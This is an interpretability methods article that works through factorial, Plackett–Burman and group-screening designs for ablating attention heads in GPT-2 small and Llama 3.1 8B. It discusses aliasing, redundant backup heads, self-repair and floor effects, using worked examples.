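Larger redundant groups cause false positives among the main effects. If A, B, C and D are all redundant with each other, only the run that ablates all eight heads does any damage. Every head then gets an estimate of 4/8 = 0.5, so the estimates don't distinguish the four idle heads from the four that matter. Groups of this size are realistic. In the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the three main name-copying heads have eight backups.

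### Five heads in sixteen runs

With five heads, 16 runs are enough to give every pair its own column. The design uses all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D and sets E = ABCD. The defining relation is I = ABCDE, a single five-letter word, so this half of the full experiment has resolution V. Multiplying the relation by one or two letters shows that each head is aliased with a four-head interaction, such as A = BCDE, and each pair with a three-head interaction, such as DE = ABC.

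The product of all five settings is +1 in every run, so each run keeps an even number of heads. Five runs ablate a single head, ten ablate three, and one ablates all five. Apart from the overall average, these 16 runs provide 15 estimates, one for each of the five heads and each of the ten pairs. A redundant pair AB gives an estimate of +2, and a serial pair CD gives an estimate of −2. These can no longer cancel, because they are in different columns.

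Redundancy among three heads is still a problem. Let A, B and C be redundant with d = 4, and let D and E be idle. Damage appears in just two runs, the one that ablates only A, B and C and the one that ablates all five heads.

| Effects | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| D, E | 0 | 0 |
| AB, AC, BC | 1 | 1 |
| DE | 1 | 0 |
| the other six pairs | 0 | 0 |

D and E have the same setting in both damaging runs, since the first keeps both and the second ablates both. These idle heads therefore seem to interact as strongly as any real pair in the circuit. Running the other half of the experiment, with E = −ABCD, changes the false estimate to −1. That half contains the intact model, all ten ways of ablating two heads and all five ways of ablating four, so it suits a researcher who wants to check pairs directly.

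Users of resolution V designs normally assume that this problem does not arise. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), for example, relies on effect sparsity to treat three-factor interactions as negligible. A redundant triple violates that assumption. Heredity helps somewhat in this example: ABC is a more plausible source of the estimate than DE because A, B and C have main effects, while D and E do not.

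Two studies from 2026 used designs of this kind on language-model systems, but their factors were not attention heads. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used a resolution IV design for four components of a coding agent. Adding a search tool lowered the score on the validation tasks by 0.037, and the other three main effects were within 0.011 of zero. The eight published averages also give an estimate of −0.010 for a column shared by two pair interactions. That is about as large as those three main effects, and the design can't show which pair it comes from. Sengupta used the five-factor resolution V design for changes to a model's training and architecture, and labeled each pair estimate with its three-factor alias. One change, a gate on the attention output, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but its main effect across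 the 16 combinations was an increase of 0.0018. So in practice, too, a factor's effect on the baseline can differ greatly from its average effect.

### How many runs a whole model needs

The table gives the smallest number of runs each approach could need for GPT-2 small (144 heads) and Llama 3.1 8B (1,024 heads).

| Approach | Minimum for k heads | 144 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | k + 1 | 145 | 1,025 |
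| Resolution III | k + 1 | 145 | 1,025 |
| Resolution IV | 2k | 288 | 2,048 |
| Resolution V | 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 | 10,441 | 524,801 |

The minimum number of runs depends on how many effects must be estimated. Each run provides one number, so N runs can separate at most N effects, including the overall average. Resolution III requires estimating the average and one effect for each head. Resolution V also requires an effect for every pair of heads, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs.

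In a resolution IV design, the average, the k main effects and the k − 1 pair interactions that involve any given head A must all have different columns. If AB and AC shared a column, for instance, B and C would have identical columns. The design therefore needs 1 + k + (k − 1) = 2k different columns.

Actual designs can need more runs than this. According to *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), the number of runs in a regular two-level fraction, the kind built from generators, must be a power of two. For 144 heads, this raises the requirement to 256 runs for resolution III and 512 for resolution IV. For 1,024 heads, both resolutions need 2,048 runs.

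Resolution V may be practical for a small model. Huang's analysis of GPT-2 small included at least one run per head, and at that pace 10,441 runs would take at most about four hours. For Llama 3.1 8B, 524,801 runs is about a hundred times as many as Bair and colleagues used for their five-round greedy search.

### Better precision, but no fewer runs than heads

None of these designs estimates k main effects in fewer than k + 1 runs. Using fewer runs requires a further assumption, usually that only a few heads matter. The advantage of a balanced design is that every run contributes to every estimate.

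Suppose each run's measured damage has an independent error with variance σ². A one-at-a-time effect is the difference between two runs, so its variance is 2σ². In a balanced design with N runs, a main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each. Each average has variance 2σ²/N, so the difference has variance 4σ²/N. With 16 runs the standard error is σ/2, the figure Sengupta uses for a single set of runs.

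With 288 runs on 144 heads, the variance of each head's estimated effect is σ²/72. This is 144 times smaller than the 2σ² from one-at-a-time ablation, so the standard error is 12 times smaller. One-at-a-time ablation would need 144 copies of each of its 145 runs, or 20,880 runs in total, to match this precision.

Ablation experiments get this benefit only if the errors are independent across runs. The errors come from the choice of prompts, so a researcher can make them independent by drawing fresh prompts for each run. If every run uses the same prompts, an unusual prompt affects every run, and adding runs doesn't average out its effect. Precision then depends mainly on the number of prompts.

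The two methods also measure different things. A main effect from a balanced design is an average over many combinations of other missing heads, and in a whole model those combinations remove a large share of the heads at once.

### Half the heads are missing in a typical run

Balance means that each head is ablated in half the runs, so an average run ablates 72 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 512 of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the columns are uncorrelated, the number of ablated heads has a standard deviation of √k/2, where k is the total number of heads. This is 6 heads for GPT-2 small, so at least three quarters of its runs must ablate between 60 and 84 heads.

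In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) zeroed a random 30%, 50% or 70% of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small without retraining it. They then tested the model on the name task and on a task about years, in which it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They also measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well, on simple stories.

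| Heads zeroed | Logit difference, name task | Accuracy, name task | Accuracy, year task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.94 | 94.8% | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| 30% | −0.71 | 36.4% | 49.9% | 140.1 |
| 50% | −0.59 | 31.0% | 1.0% | 140.7 |
| 70% | −0.24 | 41.6% | 8.2% | 538.4 |

With half the heads missing, the model can do neither task. Damage on the name task is about 3.6 logits with 30% of heads removed, 3.5 with 50% and 3.2 with 70%, so it doesn't grow as more heads are removed. This suggests that performance hits a floor once the model no longer favors the correct name. Perplexity keeps rising, so the floor applies to the task and not to the model as a whole.

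The evidence comes from one model and one random seed. The results also depend on which heads are removed. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the half of the heads with the smallest query weights, perplexity rose only to 41.2, but accuracy on the name task still fell to 45.7%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

Mean ablation might do less harm, as Li and Janson found for single components, though this may not hold when 72 heads are ablated at once. A researcher can check by running a few masks that each ablate half the heads before running the full design. If these masks all do nearly the same damage, there will be little variation from which to estimate main effects.

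### How a floor creates interactions

A floor on the logit difference makes heads interact even if their contributions add. In a constructed example, the intact model's logit difference is 3 and can't fall below 0, so the damage from removing heads can't exceed 3. Heads A and B each contribute 2 logits. The table shows how their effects depend on how much damage removing other heads has already done.

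| Damage from other heads | Neither ablated | A or B ablated | Both ablated | Main effect of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, A and B look exactly like a serial pair, since losing either one does all the damage still possible. In the last row, they seem to have no effect. A whole-model design averages over situations like these, and if most of its runs are at the floor, situations like the last row dominate the average. The main effects then shrink towards zero, and a head that matters a lot in the intact model can appear unimportant.

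The floor can also remove the difference between useful and idle heads. Suppose each head in the eight-head design contributes 1 logit and damage is again limited to 3. Every run except the intact model ablates at least four heads, so the damage is always 3. Each head's estimated main effect is 3 − 21/8 = 0.375, although ablating that head alone causes damage of 1. Each of the seven pair columns gives −0.375, so the false interactions are as large as the main effects.

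Now suppose A, B, C, D and E contribute 3 logits each, and F, G and H are idle. All 16 damages are the same as before, because any set of four heads includes at least one of the five that matter. The idle heads therefore get the same estimate as the others, 0.375. Resolution IV does not prevent this error, because the floor creates interactions of every order, including the three-head interactions that share columns with the main effects.

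These designs are therefore safer on a shortlist of heads, with the rest of the model intact. Fourteen of the 16 runs in the eight-head design ablate only four heads, which may leave the model well above the floor. On a whole model, masks that ablate only a few heads can avoid the floor, but such designs are unbalanced and can't use foldover, because reversing a mask that ablates 14 of GPT-2 small's heads would ablate the other 130.

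## Plackett–Burman: eleven name-moving heads in twelve runs

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, including three name movers, the main heads that copy names, and their eight backups. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. The backups are heads 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

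That makes eleven heads, which is exactly the number that a 12-run Plackett–Burman design can test.

### How the backups behave

Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight heads arbitrarily, keeping those that belonged to no other group and changed the logit difference by more than 2% after the ablation. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one favors the wrong name, and one writes against the name it attends to.

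Some of the compensation also comes from heads outside the eleven. In the intact model, heads 10.7 and 11.10 push the output away from the correct name. Removing the name movers weakened this effect in both heads, and 10.7 began to support the correct name.

Wang and colleagues also removed heads one after another, with every head outside the circuit already mean-ablated.

| Head removed | Logit difference afterwards |
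|---|---|
| none | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 |

The table doesn't fit well with either perfect redundancy or simple addition of the heads' contributions. If the heads were perfectly redundant, performance wouldn't change until the last one was removed. If their contributions simply added, the effect of removing a head wouldn't depend on which others were already missing. The decline is gradual, but removing 9.6 after the other two name movers improved performance. However, a single order of removal can't show which heads interact.

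### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit.

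Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect. The backup name movers also copied names on ordinary text, so "backup" describes their role on the name task but may not describe their general function.

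At least three mechanisms contribute, and each creates interactions between heads.

The first is the one above, where another head takes over the job. The second is the release of suppression. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit while a later one, reacting to it, subtracts 0.7x. If x is 4 logits, ablating the first component lowers the logit by only 1.2, because the suppression disappears too. Ablating only the suppressor raises the logit by 2.8, and ablating both lowers it by 1.2. In the −1/+1 coding the interaction is (4 − 1.2)/2 = +1.4. This has the same sign as the interaction of a redundant pair, although the suppressor can't do the first component's job.

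*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation in general is of this second kind, in which ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms operate. Its experiment removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, while suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response.

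The third mechanism is normalization. Before computing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but warn that this figure is rough. Because normalization rescales the whole stream, it can make two heads interact even if they are otherwise unrelated.

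Self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name task and found that self-repair of head 9.9 increased steadily before shifting abruptly. Results from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

### Building the twelve runs

Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published their designs in 1946, while working at the British Ministry of Supply. They wanted to estimate the effects of many factors as precisely as possible from few runs, and they treated interactions as negligible. The number of runs in their designs only has to be a multiple of four, so 148 runs would be enough for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, whereas a regular fraction needs 256.

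The 12-run design starts from a single row of signs:

+ + − + + + − − − + −

Each of the next ten rows moves the signs one place to the right, and the last sign wraps around to the front. The final row, all minuses, represents the intact model. The table labels the heads A to L, skipping I because it already stands for a column of ones. A, B and C could be the three name movers and the others the eight backups. The damages are for two constructed circuits, explained below.

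| Run | Heads ablated | Damage, circuit 1 | Damage, circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, E, F, K | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | B, C, E, F, G, L | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | A, C, D, F, G, H | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | B, D, E, G, H, J | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | C, E, F, H, J, K | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | D, F, G, J, K, L | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | A, E, G, H, K, L | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | A, B, F, H, J, L | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | A, B, C, G, J, K | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | B, C, D, H, K, L | 2 | 0 |
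| 11 | A, C, D, E, J, L | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | none | 0 | 0 |

The design ablates each of the eleven heads in six runs and each pair together in three. No run ablates more than six heads, so at least 138 of the model's 144 heads stay intact in every run, unlike in a balanced design on the whole model.

### A third of every interaction

In the seven-head design, each pair interaction was fully aliased with the main effect of one other head. Here it is partially aliased with the main effects of the nine heads outside the pair, shifting each estimate by a third of the interaction's size. Chang and Li call Plackett–Burman designs with this pattern non-geometric.

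Kane and Mandal (2020), in *A New Analysis Strategy for Designs With Complex Aliasing*, give the general formula. Suppose an analysis fits the effects β₁, whose columns form the matrix X₁, and leaves out the effects β₂, whose columns form X₂. The expected estimate is then

β₁ + Lβ₂, where L = (X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀX₂.

L is called the alias matrix. In this design the columns of X₁ are uncorrelated, so the entry of L for head C and pair AB is the mean of A·B·C over the 12 runs.

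Three runs ablate both A and B. Let t be the number of these that also ablate C. The design is balanced for every pair, so t determines how often each of the eight combinations of A, B and C occurs, and the sum of A·B·C over the twelve runs is 8t − 12.

If t were 0 or 3, C would be completely aliased with AB. A fourth head would then have to be ablated in exactly half of the three runs for each combination of A and B, which is impossible because three is odd. So t must be 1 or 2, which makes the sum −4 or +4 and the entry −1/3 or +1/3.

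Each head's estimate therefore includes a third of each of the 45 pair interactions that don't involve it, 15 with a plus sign and 30 with a minus sign. The ten interactions that involve the head contribute nothing to its estimate, because multiplying head A's column by the AB column gives column B, which sums to zero.

In circuit 1, A and B are a redundant pair with d = 4, and C independently contributes 2 logits. Circuit 2 has three redundant pairs, AB, DG and EK, each with d = 4, and their damages add. The other heads are idle.

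| Head | Circuit 1, estimate | Circuit 1, true | Circuit 2, estimate | Circuit 2, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C | 1.33 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| D | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| E | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| F | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| G | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| H | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| J | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| K | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| L | −0.67 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

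The design works reasonably well for Circuit 1. The pair's interaction is 2, so it shifts the estimate for every other head up or down by 0.67. C's estimate is 1.33 instead of 2. If F had been the independent head, its estimate would have been 2.67. The three heads that matter still have the three highest estimates.

### When several redundant pairs add up

The estimates for circuit 2 are badly misleading. F is idle, but each of the three pairs adds 0.67 to its estimate, bringing it to 2, which ties with A and K for the highest. A researcher who kept the top three heads would keep one idle head and one head from each of two pairs. B, D, E and G matter, but their estimates are the same as those of the idle heads H and J. C and L seem harmful even though they do nothing.

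Two more pairs, CH and JL, would also push F's estimate up. With all five pairs in the circuit, F would be the only idle head, yet its estimate would be 3.33. A foldover would remove these errors and bring the total to 24 runs.

If three heads A, B and C are redundant with each other, only run 9 does any damage. The six heads ablated in that run all get an estimate of 0.67, and the other five get −0.67. Ten groups of three heads would produce exactly the same damages, as would any group of four, five or six heads from run 9. The 12 runs therefore can't distinguish between 32 possible groups.

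### Untangling the estimates when few heads matter

Partial aliasing has one advantage over full aliasing, because the data can still show which pair of heads is redundant. In the seven-head design, several different circuits would produce the same damages as the redundant pair A and B. In the 12-run design, that pair on its own does damage only in runs 1, 8 and 9. No other pair is ablated together in exactly those runs, so a researcher who knows that a single redundant pair is responsible can identify it.

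The reason is a projection property, which is a property of the design restricted to a few of its columns. Since t is always 1 or 2, all eight combinations of any three heads appear at least once, so the 12 runs contain a full experiment on those heads plus a second copy of half of it. If only those three heads matter, every interaction among them can be estimated. Four heads have 16 combinations, too many for 12 runs, but the runs are still enough to estimate the average, the four main effects and the six pair interactions, provided no interaction involves three or more heads.

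It is hard to find out which three or four heads those are. In *Generating alias relationships for two-level Plackett and Burman designs*, Lin and Draper start from the factors that look most important in a first analysis. They say that when few factors matter and interactions among three or more are zero, it is often possible to separate the main effects and pair interactions of those factors, at least partially.

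That starting point can mislead. If A and B are a cancelling pair like the one described earlier, with main effects of zero and an interaction of −4, their estimates are 0, while the nine idle heads get estimates of 1.33 or −1.33.

Hamada and Wu (1992), in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing*, proposed searching for interactions from the start, using effect sparsity and heredity to limit the search. Kane and Mandal describe two versions. The first fits a separate model for each factor, containing that factor and all its pair interactions, and keeps the best one. It then adds the other main effects and selects again, adds the interactions that have at least one selected parent, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The second version tries every model that obeys heredity and has at most h effects, with h chosen in advance.

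Their standard example is an experiment on the fatigue life of castings repaired by welding. It tested seven factors in 12 runs, with the logarithm of lifetime as the response. The original 1982 analysis picked out polish (F) and heat treatment (D). Wu and Hamada later picked out polish and its interaction with final treatment (G), and these two effects fitted the data much better.

The alias formula explains how D could have got there. Each main effect in that experiment is partially aliased with 15 pair interactions. If FG is the only real one, the expected estimate for D is

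D + FG/3.

According to Kane and Mandal, the data are roughly what one would get if F and FG each had a coefficient of about 0.5 in size and the error were about 0.25 per run. D would then have an expected coefficient of about 0.17 even if heat treatment had no effect. Their method, a form of regression that shrinks weak effects to zero, also selected F and FG.

Heredity did less well in a second example, a 20-run experiment on ten factors in an automated system for refueling cars. Hamada and Wu's first method chose G and the interaction BJ, which explained 56% of the variation. This model breaks heredity because it includes neither B nor J as a main effect. Kane and Mandal's method, which enforces heredity, chose B and BJ, which explained 46%. They prefer this model because it is easier to interpret, which is a reasonable preference in engineering but isn't evidence that B has a main effect.

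Meyer and Box (1992), in *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments*, warned that ordinary analyses can miss both interactions and the factors involved in them, particularly in Plackett–Burman designs whose run count is not a power of two. They instead calculate the probability that each factor is active. For redundant heads, this seems more useful than a single best model because it can show that several heads remain uncertain.

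### Do backup heads meet the assumptions?

All of these methods require few active heads and, in practice, no interactions among three or more heads. The name-moving heads probably meet neither requirement.

Wang and colleagues chose these eleven heads because they take part in the task, so we have little reason to expect most of them to be inactive. A model with an average, eleven main effects and all 55 pair interactions has 67 unknowns, but the design has only 12 runs. The two heads that push against the correct name should also be included, though they don't fit in the design.

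Interactions among three or more heads are also likely. In the *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* experiment, almost no suppression was left after ten removals, so removing another head could not reduce it much further. The effect of removing one head therefore depends on how many others are already gone, and pairwise terms alone can't fully describe that dependence.

Suppose the eleven heads are interchangeable, and the model loses 3 logits if six or more are ablated and nothing otherwise. One of the 12 runs leaves the model intact and the other eleven each ablate exactly six heads, so the damage is 0 in the intact run and 3 in the rest. Each head's estimated effect is the mean damage in the six runs that ablate it minus the mean in the six that don't, or 3 − 15/6 = 0.5 logits.

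An additive circuit in which every head contributes 0.5 logits fits all 12 runs perfectly, so no analysis of these data, even one guided by heredity, would reveal redundancy. Ablating a single head would reveal it, because the additive circuit predicts a damage of 0.5 logits and the true damage is 0. Varying the number of heads ablated per run, rather than using only zero and six, matters more here than the choice of statistical method.

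Heredity is harder to judge. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroed four heads in a transformer's first layer and measured accuracy on a test task.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.843 |
| head 3 | 0.831 |
| head 6 | 0.807 |
| head 14 | 0.772 |
| head 15 | 0.596 |
| all four | 0.151 |
| four other heads (control) | 0.847 |
| all 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 |

The separate losses add up to 0.366, but the joint loss is 0.692, nearly twice as much. Head 15 has a large effect by itself, so a search guided by one-at-a-time results would examine its interactions. Head 3's separate loss is only 0.012, so the same search could easily miss an interaction between heads 3 and 6. The joint result is close to the accuracy with the whole layer removed, so a floor effect may be masking part of the interaction.

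Rushing and Nanda are more optimistic. They argue that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each head is important, and that a few heads matter far more than the rest. Since self-repair is usually incomplete, those heads should still stand out when ablated, even if their measured effects are too small. Rushing and Nanda add that this may fail for borderline heads and on narrow sets of prompts, where repair can be complete. The name task uses such a narrow set. Their argument also concerns ablating heads one at a time. In a Plackett–Burman design, self-repair shrinks a head's own estimate and also shifts the estimates of other heads.

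Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring the interaction directly. They ablate the main heads, then rank every other head by how much its ablation effect grows. In the −1/+1 coding, this growth is twice the interaction between that head and the main heads, with the main heads treated as a single factor. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a known backup above a head that isn't one, so a random ranking would score 0.5. On the name task, their ranking scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

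For GPT-2 small, this kind of comparison takes about 284 runs: one of the intact model, one without its three name movers, and two for each of the other 141 heads, ablated once in each condition. It requires knowing in advance which heads to remove first. It also measures each backup's interaction with the three name movers as a group, so further runs would be needed to show which of the three it replaces.

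## Group screening: ablating heads in blocks

Gong and colleagues ablated three name movers together and treated them as a single factor. Group screening does the same across a whole model. The researcher divides the heads into blocks, ablates one block at a time, and examines the heads only in blocks whose ablation hurts performance. If few heads matter, this can take far fewer runs than there are heads.

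### Two stages

Robert Dorfman proposed the method in 1943 for testing army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix several blood samples and test the mixture. A negative result cleared everyone in the group; after a positive one, the laboratory would test each member separately. In 1961 G. S. Watson adapted the idea to experiments with many factors, most of which have no effect.

For attention heads, the first stage ablates each block of g heads while the rest of the model stays intact. The second stage takes every block that did damage and ablates its heads one at a time. Let q be the share of heads that matter, and suppose they are scattered at random. The first stage costs one run per block, or 1/g runs per head. A block contains no head that matters with probability (1 − q)^g, so each head needs a second-stage run with probability 1 − (1 − q)^g. Adding the two gives

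expected runs per head = 1/g + 1 − (1 − q)^g.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so blocks of g = 8 require 128 runs in the first stage. If each head matters with probability q = 0.02, the chance that a block contains at least one head that matters is 1 − 0.98^8 = 0.149. Ablating about 19 of the blocks would therefore do damage, and testing the heads in those blocks individually would take about 153 more runs. Including one run of the intact model, the total is about 282 runs, compared with 1,025 for one-at-a-time ablation.

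The saving shrinks quickly as more heads matter.

| Share of heads that matter (q) | Best block size (g) | Expected runs for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 200 |
| 2% | 8 | 281 |
| 5% | 5 | 436 |
| 10% | 4 | 608 |
| 20% | 3 | 841 |
| 30% | 3 | 1,014 |

If more than about 31% of heads matter, no block size reduces the number of runs. The name circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Blocks of three would take about 113 runs instead of 144, which is hardly worth the extra ambiguity.

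### What a block's damage contains

All the heads in a block have the same setting in every first-stage run, so their columns are identical. If heads A and B share a block, then A = B, and the defining relation contains the two-letter word AB. The first stage therefore has resolution II, which means the main effects of heads in the same block are completely aliased with each other.

In the 0/1 coding, the damage from ablating a block is the sum of the coefficients for its single-head effects and all interactions among its heads. For eight heads, that means 8 single-head effects, 28 pair interactions and 219 interactions of three or more heads. Interactions with heads outside the block don't contribute, because those heads are left intact.

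Leaving dilution aside, a mixture of blood samples tests positive if any sample is infected and negative if all are clean. Neither rule holds for blocks of heads, as some constructed circuits show. Each circuit has two blocks of four heads, A to D and E to H, and any head not mentioned is idle.

| Circuit | Damage, block A–D | Damage, block E–H | Second stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contributes 2 logits | 2 | 0 | A does 2, the others 0 | A found |
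| A contributes 2, B contributes −2 | 0 | 0 | none | A and B missed |
| A and E redundant, d = 4 | 0 | 0 | none | A and E missed |
| A and B redundant, d = 4 | 4 | 0 | all four do 0 | damaging block, no damaging head |

When the effects of heads A and B have opposite signs, they cancel and the researcher discards the block, even though ablating one head at a time would have found both. Watson avoided this problem by assuming that the experimenter knows the direction of every effect and can choose settings that make them all point the same way. That assumption is often reasonable for a fertiliser, but for attention heads it would require knowing in advance which ones suppress the right answer.

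When the two heads of a redundant pair are in different blocks, ablating either block leaves the other head intact to compensate, so block ablation misses the pair, as one-at-a-time ablation does. Ablating the blocks two at a time would reveal it. With 128 blocks, that takes 8,128 runs, far fewer than the 523,776 needed for every pair of heads, but more than Bair and colleagues used for their greedy search.

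The last circuit gives the most useful result. If ablating a block does damage but ablating any one of its heads does none, the heads must interact, which suggests redundancy. The researcher should first check that the single-head damages don't add up to the block's damage. Four heads that each contribute 1 logit of damage would together produce 4 without interacting, and a strict threshold might reject each of them individually.

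To find the redundant heads, the researcher can ablate all but one head in the block, keeping a different one each time. Keeping either A or B brings the damage down to 0, while keeping C or D leaves it at 4. This takes one more run per head in the block, and it also works for larger redundant groups, because any one of their heads is enough to restore the task.

### Sequential bifurcation

In 1997, Bettonvil and Kleijnen published sequential bifurcation, a search that needs fewer runs, for computer simulations with hundreds of input factors. It puts the factors in a fixed order, and each run changes the first j of them together, with j varying between runs. The difference in output between two runs is the joint effect of the factors changed in only one of them.

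Suppose that among eight heads, C contributes 2 logits and G contributes 1, and their effects simply add.

| Run | Heads ablated | Damage | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | |
| 2 | A to H | 3 | at least one head matters |
| 3 | A to D | 2 | A–D contribute 2, E–H contribute 1 |
| 4 | A and B | 0 | A and B contribute 0, C and D contribute 2 |
| 5 | A to C | 2 | C contributes 2, D contributes 0 |
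| 6 | A to F | 2 | E and F contribute 0, G and H contribute 1 |
| 7 | A to G | 3 | G contributes 1, H contributes 0 |

Each new run splits one group and gives the effects of both halves. A group with no effect needs no further runs. The saving here is small, seven runs instead of nine, but it grows with the number of heads. If 20 heads out of 1,024 matter, the search takes at most 133 runs, about half as many as two-stage screening.

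Like Watson's method, sequential bifurcation assumes that all effects have the same sign, because opposing effects within a group could cancel and cause the group to be discarded. Its early runs also cause a problem in language models because they ablate so many heads. The third run on Llama 3.1 8B would ablate 512. If damage in the eight-head example can't exceed 2 logits, run 2 gives 2, the same as run 3, so E to H seem to contribute nothing and the researcher discards G. Ablating only the group under test keeps later runs further from this limit. The largest groups may still reach it, so it makes sense to start with smaller ones.

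The search can miss one head of a redundant pair. If A and E are redundant with d = 4, ablating A to D does no damage and ablating all eight heads does 4 logits of damage. The search attributes all 4 logits to the second half, so it finds E and misses A. With the heads in the opposite order, it would find A and miss E. Running the search in both directions is therefore a check for redundancy that takes few extra runs. Bettonvil and Kleijnen also describe a foldover version, which assigns 2 logits to each half, the correct main effects of A and E, but takes twice as many runs.

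### How to form the blocks

Random blocks suit the run-count formula, but they nearly always put two redundant heads in different blocks. With 1,024 heads in blocks of eight, the chance that a given pair shares a block is 7/1,023, or about 0.7%. Repeating the screen with new random blocks gives each pair another small chance of sharing one, and random masks extend this approach by letting the groups overlap.

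Using layers as blocks is simple, but it can put heads with opposing effects in the same block. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, contains a name mover, four of its backups and head 10.7, which makes the correct name less likely. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested OLMo 1B on continuing a pattern of random tokens that had appeared earlier. Ablating five heads in the first layer raised the loss by 1.85, while ablating all 16 raised it by 1.78. Xu concludes that the other 11 heads contribute almost nothing or are redundant with the five, but cancellation between heads would also fit these figures. The evidence for either explanation is weak, because the intact model got only 1% of the answers right.

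Grouping heads by layer also separates heads that work together at different depths. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by how closely the directions one head writes to in the residual stream match those a later head reads from. This gave five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so using each layer as a block would split every community into at least eight pieces.

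A third option is to group heads as the architecture does. In Llama 3.1 8B, each set of four heads shares one set of keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head can attend to and what it copies. This gives 256 blocks of four, and at q = 0.02 the screen would take about 335 runs. Heads that share keys and values may have related functions, but each has its own queries and output weights, so a block can still contain heads with opposite effects. Redundant heads that don't share keys and values still fall in different blocks.

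Grouping by function is the best way to catch redundancy, since heads with the same function end up in the same block. It can also save runs. If 20 important heads fall in three blocks of eight, the screen takes 128 + 24 = 152 runs instead of about 281. However, the researcher needs a measure of function before the screen begins, and that measure may be wrong. Xu grouped heads that tend to focus their attention on the same prompts. On ordinary text, removing the selected group from two standard models did more damage than removing random groups of equal size. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, removing the selected group improved predictions. A screen that follows up only on damage would discard such a group, so ranking blocks by the absolute size of their effect is safer.

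### Block searches against gradients

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used block searches as baselines for finding the components with the largest effects without testing every one. They worked with Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. For attention, they treated the query, key, value and output of each head at each token position as separate components, so even a short prompt had thousands. Their intervention replaced a component's activation with its activation on a second prompt.

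Their Blocks method assigns components to blocks at random and measures each block. It then tests components one at a time, starting with the block that had the largest effect in either direction and continuing until the budget runs out. The method has no threshold for discarding blocks, so a block whose components' effects cancel goes to the end of the queue but stays in the search. Their Hierarchical method places small blocks inside larger ones and splits the most promising block first. This avoids choosing a single block size, which is a tradeoff because large blocks contain many irrelevant components and small blocks take many runs to measure.

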